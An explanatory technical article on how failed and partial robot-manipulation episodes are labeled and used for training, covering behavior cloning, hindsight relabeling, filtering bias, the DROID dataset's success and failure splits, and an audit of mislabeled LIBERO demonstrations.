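# Intended-task labels and achieved-outcome labels for failed and partial robot episodes

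## What the label on a robot episode says, and the ways to treat a failure

A robot policy is a learned function that chooses a robot's next action from its camera images, joint positions and, in most current systems, a sentence such as "put the cup in the bowl". Engineers train these policies on episodes. An episode is a recording of one attempt by a robot, with its camera images, actions and labels. Many policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images or video together with text and outputs text, and is then trained further on episodes to output robot actions.

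The sentence attached to a robot episode normally names the intended task. Robots often fail, and the sentence may then not match the motion. For example, an episode labeled "put the cup in the bowl" may show the robot putting in a sponge. The people building the dataset can discard that episode, keep it unchanged, keep it but mark it as a failure, or relabel it with what the robot actually did. Their choice affects how a policy trained on the data responds when a user gives it the original instruction.

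### Where the sentence comes from

In LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library from the company Hugging Face, the operator types the task before the robot moves. The recording command in Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* specifies 30 episodes and one task string, "put the red brick in a bowl", so all 30 get the same label. During recording, the right arrow key saves an episode, and the left arrow key deletes it and starts a retry. Deleted attempts never reach the dataset, so the left arrow key gives operators a simple way to filter out failures. When running a trained policy, the user also types a task before the robot starts.

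*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, distinguishes teleoperation, where a human controls the robot throughout, from scripted motion and from rollouts, which a learned policy produces on its own. Rollouts require little human effort, and they reflect the current policy's tendencies. They also account for most episodes in which the robot does something other than the intended task, since a person told to move the cup will rarely pick up the sponge instead.

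Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* documentation describes a storage format that holds video from each camera, a table of robot states, actions and timestamps, and a task description in ordinary language. The documented layout has no field for how the attempt went, so dataset builders add their own. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a release of real-robot episodes in this format, includes a success class for each episode and a reward of 1.0 on the last frame of each successful one.

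A robot episode normally has one instruction that covers every timestep. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, write an episode as a sequence of triples (observation, action, instruction) in which the instruction never changes, although the robot approaches, grasps, carries and releases along the way. They worry that policies then use language only to identify the task. To test this, they kept the same demonstrations but added descriptions of the motion in each segment to the instructions. The retrained models moved in the direction that a verbal correction named in about 84% of evaluated episodes, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original instructions and 50% for chance. Task success did not rise consistently. Because only the labels differed, the change in how the policies used language came from the labels alone.

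The *intended-task label* is the instruction that the operator or policy received at the start of the episode. An *achieved-outcome label* is an instruction that the recorded behavior did fulfil, which a person or a model writes after the episode. A *success flag* records whether the episode fulfilled its intended-task label. For a clean success, the intended-task label is also true of the outcome, so the distinction doesn't matter.

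Some success flags come from human ratings. In RH20T, a teleoperation collection of about 110,000 trajectories, the operator rates each recording from 0 to 9. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how well VLMs judge robot success, counts ratings of 0 (a robot fault) and 1 (a completed run that missed the goal) as failures and ratings of 2 or higher as successes. In simulation, a programmed check on the environment can set the flag without a human.

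### Behavior cloning copies a conditional distribution

The plainest way to turn episodes into a policy is behavior cloning: train the network to reproduce the recorded action, given the observation and the label. For policies that output probabilities, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) sets out. Writing π for the policy:

loss = average over recorded timesteps of −log π(action | observation, instruction)

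The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to whatever the robot did at that moment under that sentence. Over the whole data distribution, the average splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the recorded actions given the observation and instruction, which training cannot touch. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's conditional distribution and the policy's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. The best possible clone therefore satisfies

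π(action | observation, instruction) = p(action | observation, instruction)

where p stands for the frequencies in the data. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states this result with its conditions. The network has to be able to represent the distribution, the optimizer has to find the exact minimum, and the average has to run over the true data distribution instead of a finite sample. Yu also conditions on the full history, so that past observations and actions sit beside the instruction. No real policy meets these conditions, but they identify the target that training pulls toward.

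The behavior-cloning loss has no term for success, so the cloned policy learns to respond to "put the cup in the bowl" by imitating whatever robots did in the recordings with that label.

A cloned policy can copy even the operator's pauses. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost arm, and the most common failure was never moving the arm from its rest pose. This happened in 96% of rollouts of Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, when its training demonstrations included the idle frames before the operator moved. All of those demonstrations could have carried a success flag. Cutting the idle frames took four paired Diffusion Policy setups from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. The proportion of idle frames may explain this. If the operator waits 30 frames before moving, the data at the rest pose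 contain 30 frames of staying still for each frame of starting to move, so a policy that copies these proportions and sees only the current image stays still with probability 30/31.

Another condition in Yu's analysis matters for bad labels. The clone reproduces the demonstrator's whole trajectories only if the demonstrator acted on information that the policy also receives. For example, a colleague might call out "take the sponge instead" when the recording doesn't capture it and the label still mentions the cup. In the data the policy receives, the operator sometimes goes for the sponge for no visible reason when the instruction is about the cup, and the ideal clone will do the same at the same rate.

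### Four kinds of failure

Failed episodes vary widely, and how much a policy can still learn from one depends a lot on what went wrong.

In some failed episodes, the arm stayed at rest, or the gripper closed without grasping anything and the objects ended up where they began. No instruction a user would plausibly give describes such an episode.

Sometimes the robot completed the wrong task, or the right one with the wrong object. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built a simulated benchmark in which every scene allows several plausible tasks, and their software detects when a failed rollout completes one of the others. They call these distractor tasks and define a language-following rate

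L = S / (S + D)

with S the success rate and D the rate of distractor-task completion. In other words: given that the policy finished something, how often was it the right thing? The strongest policy they tested was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. On familiar tasks it succeeded in 62.8% of rollouts with L at 87.6%, which works out to a distractor task in about 9% of rollouts. On object categories absent from the benchmark's training set, success fell to 26.4% and L to 44.1%. That puts D at about a third, so on unfamiliar objects π0.5 finished a wrong task more often than the right one. Its mistakes were fairly sensible ones, such as picking up an apple when the instruction asked for a tomato.

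A more capable policy can make more of these errors than a weaker one. π0.5 completed distractor tasks more often than the much weaker diffusion policy in the same benchmark. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to π0.5 being better at grasping and placing in general, so that once it heads for the wrong object, it tends to complete the task. *APT* (2026), which proposes a pretraining method for better instruction following, reports that π0.5 failed all 20 trials that chained several subtasks together, and that every failure concerned language. Twelve were errors about which subtask to perform or when to switch, and eight were errors about the target within a subtask. *I-FailSense* (2025) notes that AHA, an earlier failure taxonomy, has six categories of control error but only one, wrong target object, for a mismatch between instruction and action.

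In other episodes the robot completed part of the task. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes sponges that land on the rim of a pot instead of inside it, and errors that build up over long tasks, often after the robot has done part of the work. The intended-task label fits the early part of such an episode, but when one sentence labels every timestep, it applies to the bad release as well as the good grasp.

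Finally, the robot may err and then recover. These episodes often end in success, so the flag marks them as successes and a filter keeps them whole, including the error. *Echo* (2026), a VLA that predicts a task-status signal alongside its actions, keeps only part of such an episode for training. When an operator takes over from a failing policy, training leaves out the actions before the takeover "to avoid imitating unsuccessful behavior" and keeps the corrective ones. It also leaves out the padding at the end of a recovery segment, because a segment may end before the task does and the policy could learn to stop early. This approach seems right, because recoveries start from states that clean demonstrations rarely include, and the policy should learn to recover from those states without learning the errors that led to them.

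Software detects some kinds of failure much more reliably than others. *Guardian* (2025), a VLM for detecting manipulation failures, caught 96% of no-progress failures and 85% of wrong-object failures during execution, but only 61% of cases where the robot handled the right object and left it in the wrong state or place. If a model like this is used to mark episodes as successes or failures, these near misses are the failures most likely to be marked as successes.

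### One hundred attempts at a cup

Suppose 100 episodes all carry the intended-task label "put the cup in the bowl". In 60 of them, the cup ends up in the bowl, including any in which the robot recovers from a mistake. In 20, the gripper misses the cup and nothing moves. In 12, the robot puts the sponge in the bowl, and in 8 it lifts the cup and drops it. If every scene has a cup, a sponge and a bowl, and nothing in the first image predicts the outcome, these counts determine how an ideal clone behaves when it starts from that image.

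| Treatment | Episodes used | Response to "put the cup in the bowl" | Other instructions learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 60 | Cup in bowl 100% | None |
| Keep, unmarked | 100 | Cup in bowl 60%, missed grasp 20%, sponge in bowl 12%, cup dropped 8% | None |
| Keep, marked | 100 | With the success mark: cup in bowl 100%. With the failure mark: missed grasp 50%, sponge in bowl 30%, cup dropped 20% | None |
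| Relabel | 72 to 100 | Cup in bowl 100% | "Put the sponge in the bowl" (12 episodes), possibly "lift the cup" (8) |

Filtered behavior cloning, which trains only on successful episodes, gives the cleanest result for the cup, but it discards 40 recordings, including 12 good demonstrations of moving a sponge.

Keeping everything unmarked gives a policy that fails as often as its data did. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's account of a VLA that learns from its own experience, makes the same point: a policy that merely copies its earlier behavior will keep making the same mistakes. The table actually understates the trouble, because it describes only the starting image. Consider the moment when the gripper hovers over the sponge. Among these 100 episodes, only the 12 sponge episodes contain that view, and in all 12 the robot goes on to pick the sponge up. So

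p(pick up the sponge | gripper over the sponge, "put the cup in the bowl") = 1.

At the start, the mismatched labels cause a drop of 12 percentage points. Once the robot is over the sponge, they train it to do the opposite of the instruction. If the dataset also contains correctly labeled sponge episodes, the robot learns to take the same action there whether the instruction is "cup" or "sponge".

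Another option is to train the policy on both successes and failures, with a success flag as an extra input that the user sets to "success" at run time. In theory, this should match filtering out the failures, because p(action | observation, instruction, success) is the distribution of actions within the successful episodes. In practice, the network shares weights across all the data, so the failures could help it learn visual features or how objects move, but they could also hurt its performance. If the robot drops a cup and it lands on its side, there may be no data marked as successful for that situation, so the policy has to extrapolate.

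The simplest kind of label, success or failure for a whole episode, did badly in one direct test. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a π0.5 policy that averaged 49.50% on four simulated tasks. Each task had 50 demonstrations, plus 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts of that policy. Fine-tuning all the weights on the demonstrations alone raised the average to 52.75%. As a comparison, they also trained with rollouts, appending "success: True" or "success: False" to the instruction, then asked for True at test time. This gave 40.75%, worse than no fine-tuning. Labeling short chunks of action instead of whole episodes gave 46.00%.

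More than half of the gap between 52.75% and 40.75% in the FailPatch result comes from a single task, placing bread in a basket, where success was 29% with episode marks and 55% without rollouts. The successful rollouts also came from a policy that failed about half the time, so their motions may have been shakier than a demonstrator's. And a true-or-false suffix on a whole episode is a very crude mark. Physical Intelligence uses a finer one in advantage conditioning, where an extra input indicates whether each action was better than expected. The FailPatch result is evidence against crude marks, but it doesn't show whether finer ones would help.

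Hindsight relabeling replaces the intended-task label with an achieved-outcome label. The 12 sponge episodes become correct demonstrations of "put the sponge in the bowl". For the 8 drops, "lift the cup" is true of the first half. If that label also covers the second half, the policy learns to let go of the cup after lifting it, so someone has to cut the recording before the drop. The best label for the 20 missed grasps is something like "move the gripper next to the cup", which is true but is an instruction hardly anyone will ever give. This is why the table gives a range for the number of episodes.

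For the cup instruction itself, relabeling and filtering give the same ideal policy, but relabeling also creates a training incentive to use the instruction. If every episode in a kind of scene carries the same words, then p(action | observation, instruction) equals p(action | observation), and a network can ignore language without increasing its loss. Wilcox and colleagues designed their scenes around this problem, and when they scrambled the instructions, π0.5's success rate dropped substantially. With 60 cup episodes and 12 relabeled sponge episodes from similar scenes, a policy that ignored the words could do no better than guess, five to one in favor of the cup, which would raise its loss.

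That benefit depends on the new sentences being true, and a VLM may write false ones. Even when the sentences are true, imitating relabeled episodes can provably make a policy worse.

### Filtering also changes which scenes remain

Now split the same 100 attempts by where the cup started. In 50 of them it stood near the robot, and 90% of those succeeded. In the other 50 it stood at the edge of the table, and 30% succeeded. That makes 45 successes near the robot and 15 at the edge, 60 in all. Edge cases were half of what the robot attempted and are a quarter of what the filter keeps. In general,

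share after filtering = share before × success rate there / overall success rate

which for the edge is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25.

This would be harmless for an ideal clone, because the conditional distribution is separate for each observation and 15 good edge episodes point to the same behavior as 50 would. A real network has finite data and minimizes an average loss, so it gets fewer examples of the scenes where it was already weak, and errors in those scenes count for less in the average. To match the 45 successes near the robot, the operator would need about 150 attempts at the edge. Keeping all 100 episodes preserves the even split of scenes, whether or not the failures are marked. Relabeling preserves it only to the extent that the edge failures can be given a usable new sentence.

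Collecting replacements for the discarded episodes may not fix this imbalance. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a simulated manipulation benchmark, a scripted expert performs the tasks, and the pipeline discards any episode without a full score and collects it again, up to 50 episodes per task and difficulty level. This guarantees equal counts per task, but the spread of starting positions within a task depends on how the pipeline retries. If each retry draws a new starting position, the kept episodes in the cup example would still favor the easy spot three to one. Retrying from the same position until the expert succeeds would keep the starting positions balanced, though the hard ones would take longer.

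Real datasets meet the conditions for this effect, and some show the effect itself. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* (2026), a simulated navigation dataset, keeps only successful episodes. Its automatic controller succeeds in about 80–90% of attempts in an open-plan office but only about 40–60% in a warehouse and a hospital, where narrow corridors trigger the check for a stalled robot. Separate quotas for each scene can restore the balance between buildings, but they don't correct for the failed episodes discarded from narrow corridors within the warehouse.

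*MimicGen* (2023) describes a system that adapts a few human demonstrations to many new scenes and keeps the attempts that succeed. The paper confirmed a bias toward certain starting scenes in some of the generated datasets. Wilcox and colleagues built their data pipeline on an improved MimicGen and found that, in any one region of the table, the frequency of starting positions differed from an unbiased dataset by at most about 15%. In the cup example the deviation is 50%. The size of this bias depends on how unevenly the robot succeeds, and a dataset builder can measure it only by logging where the discarded attempts began.

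### How common it is to throw failures away

Ye and colleagues report that failed, near-failed and suboptimal trajectories are "frequently discarded or only coarsely labeled". Their table of 44 real-robot datasets lists failure labels for two, RoboMIND and RoboMIND 2.0.

That count probably slightly understates how many datasets record outcomes. The same table lists two early grasping collections as recording grasp success, and it does not count the operator ratings in RH20T or the separation of failures from successes in DROID, a large teleoperation dataset. Projects also did not always discard failures. Early grasping projects ran scripted attempts in bulk and automatically recorded whether each one succeeded.

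Ye and colleagues want future datasets to keep failures and to record more about each one than a yes-or-no flag. They ask for when the failure began, its cause, how the state of the objects and robot changed, and any recovery that followed. The cup example supports their view, because a failure flag gives the same label to 20 missed grasps, 12 well-executed sponge placements and 8 dropped cups. Someone who later wants only the sponge episodes has to watch all 40 videos again.

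## The DROID dataset: successes described by crowd workers, failures set apart

DROID is a large public dataset of people steering a robot arm through everyday tasks in homes, offices and labs. It includes the failed episodes, which most projects throw away. Paid crowd workers later watched recordings and wrote instructions for them, but apparently only for the successes. If so, the failures lack the workers' sentences about what the robot did and have only a vague prompt that the collector saw before starting.

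*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a year of data collection by 50 people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. They all used the same setup: a Franka Panda arm with two cameras beside it and one on its wrist, steered with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset.

### How an episode gets its labels

A session begins when the collector moves the robot to a new scene, such as a different kitchen counter, and positions and calibrates the cameras. The collector then enters every task the scene allows, by ticking suggestions or typing. Before each episode, the software picks one of these tasks at random and displays it. Khazatsky and colleagues randomized the prompts to keep collectors from drifting toward easy tasks and nearby objects, though filtering out the failures afterward undoes part of that balance. The software occasionally prompts the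 collector to change the scene, for example by adjusting the lighting or adding an object. After at most 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of recording, the collector moves to a new scene.

According to DROID's data collection guide, collectors could press one button to begin recording or another to draw a different task if necessary. They were asked to stick to the requested tasks but to "use your best judgment". The prompt is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of what a collector was trying to do. The redraw button also weakens the safeguard against collectors favoring easy tasks, because they could redraw until they got one.

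The guide mentions 20 abstract tasks and 20 specific instances of them. This short list matters for working out what labels the failures have.

When an episode ended, the collector marked whether it had succeeded, and the software stored that mark with the episode's other details. Crowd workers on the labeling platform tasq.ai, working independently, later wrote up to three instructions per episode. These instructions describe the task performed in the recording, so they are achieved-outcome labels. The prompt is the intended-task label, and the collector's mark is the success flag.

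Suppose a collector, prompted to move an object into or out of a container, puts an orange in a bowl. The prompt describes the result correctly, but a crowd worker's instruction, "put the orange in the bowl", gives a policy far more to learn from. Khazatsky and colleagues also used the crowd workers' instructions to get DROID's headline figure of 86 tasks, by extracting the verbs, merging synonyms and counting what was left.

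### How many successes and failures there are

Khazatsky and colleagues report 76,000 successful episodes and roughly 16,000 that collectors marked "not successful", so about 17% of the recorded episodes failed. The team released the failures but did not count them toward the size of DROID.

*Ctrl-World* (2025) and *UniT* (2026) give different numbers, both listing 95,599 episodes with about 76,000 successes and 19,000 failures. The 19,000 may come from subtracting 76,000 from a total that had grown since the DROID paper. One line in a later release of annotations from the DROID team supports this explanation. It gives 75,000 annotated episodes as 95% of all successes, which implies about 79,000 successes and fewer than 17,000 failures. But another line in the same file treats 75,000 as the number of successes, so the release doesn't confirm the explanation.

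In *DROID* (April 2026), the chip company NVIDIA published the raw recordings converted to Hugging Face's LeRobotDataset v3.0 format. The format has no outcome field, so NVIDIA made two separate datasets, in directories named "success" and "failure". Loading only the "success" dataset excludes the failed episodes without any filtering code.

NVIDIA's totals are well below the paper's, probably because some raw recordings never reached public storage. According to DROID's documentation, the team missed 20% of the raw episodes when copying them to the release location and has promised a fix. In *droid_360p*, a lower-resolution version of the data, XinxuanLuM found public raw video for only 72,112 of 95,658 episodes, very close to NVIDIA's total of 71,907.

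Another conversion, *droid lerobot*, puts 92,233 episodes into a single training split. That is about the sum of the 76,000 successes and 16,000 failures, so the split almost certainly contains both.

| Version | Successes | Failures | Distinct task entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazatsky and colleagues | about 76,000 | about 16,000 | Not given |
| *Ctrl-World* and *UniT* | about 76,000 | about 19,000 | Not given |
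| NVIDIA | 57,639 | 14,268 | 53,086 for successes, 52 for failures |
| *droid lerobot* | 92,233 in one split | | 31,308 |

### What the 52 entries are

A LeRobot dataset stores each distinct task sentence once, and every timestep points to an entry in that list. NVIDIA's set of successes has 53,086 entries for 57,639 episodes, so nearly every episode has its own sentence. The failures have 52 entries for 14,268 episodes, about 274 episodes per entry. Fifty-two sentences are too few for crowd workers to have described each video in their own words.

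NVIDIA does not explain the entries, but the raw metadata makes their origin fairly clear. The documentation of Daft, a library for processing large datasets, shows some sample rows, each with a success mark and a field called "current_task". Among the failures, that field begins with phrases such as "Move object into or out of", "Use cloth to clean something" and "Do anything you like". These look like items from the collectors' menu. The successes in the sample have the same kind of text, including "Move object into or out of".

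So the 52 entries are almost certainly collection prompts. The guide's 20 abstract and 20 specific tasks would account for 40 of them, and the rest could be reworded or typed tasks. Successful episodes have prompts too, but NVIDIA presumably used the crowd instructions for those because they were available, and fell back on the prompts for the failures.

The DROID annotation release and the 52 entries make it very likely that crowd workers never described the failures, though no one on the team states this outright. Khazatsky and colleagues write that they labeled "each episode", which could include failures. However, the release, which the team presents as the full set of language annotations, covers only successful episodes, and its sample code for matching annotations to recordings searches only the folders named "success".

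### Training on the failures anyway

Running behavior cloning on NVIDIA's two directories merged together differs from the cup example, because DROID's successes and failures have hardly any sentences in common. In the cup example, successes and failures shared one sentence, so the cloned policy failed as often as the episodes it was trained on.

An ideal clone that receives "put the orange in the bowl" copies the episodes with that label, all of which succeeded. If a user instead types one of the 52 prompts word for word, the clone has only failures to copy:

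p(episode succeeded | "Move object into or out of a container") ≈ 0

(The wording after "out of" is a guess.) The style of the instruction has become an unintended marker of failure, so the robot acts competently when given a specific instruction but fumbles when given a generic one.

A real network won't separate the two groups so neatly, because it turns sentences into vectors, and sentences with similar vectors tend to produce similar actions. If failures are trained under a generic prompt about drawers, the network could repeat those failures when given a short, reasonable request such as "open the drawer", and users who give vague instructions would probably be affected most.

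The prompts would be poor training labels even if every episode had succeeded. "Move object into or out of" something does not specify the object or the direction. On a counter with four loose objects and a bowl, it could describe at least four different motions, so the policy would learn little about which words should produce which motion.

The engineer could make the labels consistent by using the stored prompt for both successes and failures. That would bring back the original problem, since by NVIDIA's counts about 20% of the episodes under those prompts would be failures. The successes would also lose their detailed sentences.

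Leaving the instruction blank for failures creates a less obvious problem if some successes also lack an instruction. If 5% of the successes have no crowd instruction, the blank label covers about 4,000 successes and 16,000 failures, and a policy running without an instruction would imitate data in which four out of five episodes failed. *droid lerobot* may have a milder version of this problem. It has only 31,308 task entries for 92,233 episodes, and the crowd workers had not finished when DROID first came out, so many of its successes and failures may share a blank instruction.

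It's also possible to train on the failures by accident. The training-ready version of DROID has three instruction fields per timestep but no dedicated success field. The documentation describes its reward field as 1 on the final step "for demos" but doesn't give the value for a failed attempt. To exclude failures, an engineer has to know to filter on the path to the original file, which should show the outcome because the raw release sorts episodes into folders by outcome.

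*I-FailSense*, which trains a VLM to detect mismatches between instruction and behavior, uses DROID demonstrations as correct examples and pairs them with randomly chosen wrong instructions to make incorrect ones. The dataset has 6,000 training examples and 276 test examples, half of them mismatched, all from one category of task. DROID's real failures would have been a poor substitute, because a description like moving some object into or out of something is too vague to check against a video. But a random instruction usually differs from the video more than a real near miss would, so these examples are probably easier to detect than the failures a robot produces.

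### What one yes-or-no mark leaves out

Two episodes in the Daft sample have the same failure mark and the same prompt, the one about moving an object into or out of something. One lasts 187 timesteps, or about 12 seconds at DROID's 15 timesteps per second. The other lasts 26 timesteps, or 1.7 seconds. That is hardly enough time to reach for an object, so the collector may have started recording by mistake or given up at once.

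Most failures are longer than that. By NVIDIA's counts, the average failure lasts about 17 seconds and the average success about 22, and the failures total about 69 hours. Those hours must include a good deal of real manipulation. The mark doesn't show whether the collector missed the object, dropped it halfway, or did everything right until the last second.

When the software displays an open-ended prompt such as "Do anything you like", the collector privately picks a goal and judges the result against it. If the collector marks a failure, the metadata records that, but the episode's nominal intended-task label doesn't specify a task. No one else can know what the collector was attempting.

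Another prompt in the sample asks for "any two tasks" in a row. A collector who completes one and fails the other has reason to mark the episode a failure, which would put a good demonstration of the completed task in the failure folder. The standard for success probably varied too, because 50 people each judged their own work.

The failure folder probably contains few episodes in which the robot skillfully does the wrong task. Khazatsky and colleagues list earlier datasets by how researchers collected them. RoboNet's 162,000 episodes came from scripted motion, and MT-Opt's 800,000 came from scripts and learned policies. BC-Z's 26,000 and RT-1's 130,000 came from people steering the robot, as DROID's did. Since people seldom carry out the wrong task, few of DROID's 16,000 failures are likely to turn into clean demonstrations of some other task, although the "any two tasks" episodes are promising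 candidates.

### What published training recipes do with the failures

Khazatsky and colleagues left DROID episodes marked "not successful" out of their policy training. They trained diffusion policies with a language input on six tasks, such as closing a waffle maker and cooking lentils. Half of each training batch came from 50 to 150 demonstrations of the target task, and the other half came from DROID. They report that, averaged over the tasks, the policies beat the next-best method by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 when the experimenters added distracting objects or swapped the target object.

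The experiment compared training on DROID's successes with training without DROID and training with Open X-Embodiment, a pool of older robot datasets. No comparison added the failures back in, so the experiment is good evidence that DROID's successes help but doesn't show whether the failures would have hurt.

For this experiment, Khazatsky and colleagues trained on only the roughly 40,000 successful episodes that had crowd-written instructions at the time. They excluded some 36,000 other successes because nobody had described them yet, more than twice the number of episodes they excluded as failures.

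World models are a different case. A world model predicts what the cameras will see next, given the current view and the actions the robot is about to take. Its target is

p(next observation | current observation, action)

and neither the instruction nor the success flag appears in it. If the gripper closes on air and the cup stays put, the recording is a correct example of what happens when a gripper closes on air. A misleading prompt does no harm, because the model never receives it.

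*Ctrl-World* trains this kind of model on DROID, including the failures. The model predicts all three camera views from the next 15 actions, which cover one second. The paper calls including varied actions and failure data "crucial" for simulating a wide range of futures. One use of the model is testing policies without a robot, and a simulator trained only on successes might show the cup rising after a missed grasp. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found that existing world models do predict failed executions less well than successful ones.

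*PlayWorld* (2026) also starts from DROID. Its developers pretrained a video model on what they call the full dataset, with the gripper's pose as the control input, before fine-tuning it. "Full" probably includes the failures, although DROID's official count of 76,000 episodes excludes them.

Other projects use DROID as plain video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a model that predicts video in a compressed internal form, has a robot version trained on four-second clips from the raw release. Its developers discarded recordings shorter than four seconds, which left under 62 hours. That rule filters by length instead of outcome, so it would remove the 1.7-second failure in the Daft sample but keep the 12-second one. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses about 96 hours of DROID video without labels, along with 30 hours from another dataset, RoboSet. For models like these, the 52 prompts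 make no difference, and the value of a failed episode depends mostly on the motion it contains.

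## Episodes kept under an instruction they do not match: an audit on LIBERO

One way to measure the harm from wrong instructions is to take good demonstrations and change only their instructions. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, using LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They gave some demonstrations the wrong instruction, tried several methods of finding them, and trained policies on the data each method kept. The robot's motion was competent in every demonstration, as in the 12 sponge episodes of the cup example.

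LIBERO groups its tasks into suites of ten. According to *LIBERO* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, all tasks in LIBERO-Goal start with the same objects in the same positions, and only the goal differs. In LIBERO-Object, each task is to pick up a different item and put it in a basket. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) notes that tasks in the Object and Spatial suites use different layouts. A policy could therefore learn to recognize the task from the layout. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks with several steps.

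### Mislabeling 30% of the demonstrations

Holk and colleagues set the error rate at 30% and chose which episodes to mislabel in two ways. In one version, they found episodes whose video resembled a different task and gave them that task's instruction, as an annotator who confused two similar tasks might. In the other, they sorted each task's episodes into five clusters of similar videos and mislabeled a fraction of one cluster, to imitate a systematic error. Five equal clusters would each hold 20% of a task's episodes, so the overall error rate in this version was probably below 30%.

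Their detection method is called Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF). It assumes that an episode should resemble other episodes with the same label, and it works like this:

1. Convert each episode into three vectors, one for each of the two cameras and one for the robot's states and actions. A pretrained video model supplies the camera vectors, and a small network trained without any instructions supplies the third.
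2. For each vector, find the 30 nearest episodes and let them vote for their own labels, with closer episodes counting for more.
3. Average the vectors of all episodes that share a label, and score each label by how close its average is to the episode.
4. Combine the two scores as p(task) ∝ √(neighbor score × average score), so that a task needs support from both.
5. Give each of the three sources a weight r = 1 − H / log C, where H is the entropy of its task probabilities and C is the number of tasks. A blocked camera that can't tell the tasks apart gets a weight near zero.
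6. Raise each source's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them. If the most probable task differs from the episode's label, flag the episode and propose that task as the new label.

Some neighbors have wrong labels too, but if 30% are wrong at random, about 21 of the 30 still vote for the correct label. The vote fails when most similar episodes share the same error. In the cup example, all 100 episodes have the cup instruction, so MMPF would have no other label to propose and would miss the sponge episodes. MMPF needs a fixed list of tasks and several correctly labeled episodes of each.

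On LIBERO-Goal, MMPF scored about 90 to 92 on F1, which combines how many mismatches a method finds with how many of its flags are right. No other method scored above 72. Whenever MMPF correctly flagged a LIBERO episode, its proposed label was also correct. Holk and colleagues used the same video vectors to choose the wrong labels and to detect them, which they acknowledge contributed to this perfect record.

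### Success rates after filtering

Holk and colleagues compared MMPF with three other filters. Confident Learning trains a classifier on the labels and flags episodes whose labels disagree with its predictions. The retrieval baseline scores how well each video matches the text of its instruction. LEMoN uses nearest neighbors among both the videos and the instructions. For each filter, they removed the flagged episodes and trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, three times with different random seeds.

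| Filter | Goal | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 | CF-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 70.3% | 86.2% | 51.0% | 15.0% |
| Confident Learning | 62.8% | 66.2% | 85.8% | 52.3% | 30.8% |
| Retrieval | 66.0% | 68.0% | 85.0% | 50.5% | 29.5% |
| LEMoN | 45.3% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 17.0% | 24.5% |
| MMPF | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.2% | 51.2% | 30.9% |

(CF-Object is a changed version of LIBERO-Object that asks for a different item from the one the scene usually goes with.)

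The gain on Goal is convincing because the 95% confidence intervals, about 51–67% without filtering and 72–83% with MMPF, don't overlap. On Spatial they overlap widely, at 58–82% and 63–91%, so the rise from 70.3% to 76.7% could be chance. The paper also says that retrieval beat no filtering on both suites, but its results support this only for Goal. On Spatial, retrieval (68.0%) and the other two rival methods all scored below the unfiltered policy's 70.3%.

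On Object and LIBERO-10, filtering didn't help, and LEMoN's filter cut LIBERO-10 success by two thirds. Holk and colleagues don't explain that drop. Perhaps LEMoN mistakenly removed demonstrations mostly from a few tasks, leaving those tasks with hardly any. The comparison lacks a policy trained on the original, correct labels, so we can't tell how much of the success lost to wrong labels MMPF recovered.

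### Why the same error rate does different damage

Suppose a certain scene only ever appears with one task, putting the alphabet soup in the basket, and 30% of its episodes name some other item. The robot fetches the soup in all of them, so

p(fetch soup | soup scene, any instruction) = 1.

An ideal clone of this data still passes a test that shows it the soup scene and asks for soup. In Goal, ten tasks share one starting scene, and only the instruction can tell them apart. If the wrong labels are spread evenly across the tasks,

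p(do the named task | shared scene, instruction) = 0.7

and the clone heads for a wrong task 30% of the time. The measured damage is close to this. The unfiltered policy's 58.7% on Goal is about 76% of the rate with MMPF.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a policy on LIBERO without instructions to test how well the task can be inferred from the scene alone. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instructions given to normally trained policies at test time, but still measured success at the original task. They replaced either the object names with random nouns or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, such as a request to inspect a rusty umbrella. The last three columns give their results for π0.5.

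| Suite | No instructions in training (Lian and colleagues) | Correct instruction (Jiang and colleagues) | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 9.8% | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

Without instructions, a policy on Goal does about as well as one that picks among the ten tasks at random. With a random sentence, all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested fell to 12% or lower on Goal. Replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced success less, probably because the rest of the sentence often identifies the task. The verb stays, and "stove" isn't on the list of words to replace, so a Goal instruction about the stove still mentions it. The drops on Spatial and Object under random sentences are harder to interpret, because a nonsense sentence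 is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt the policy for that reason alone.

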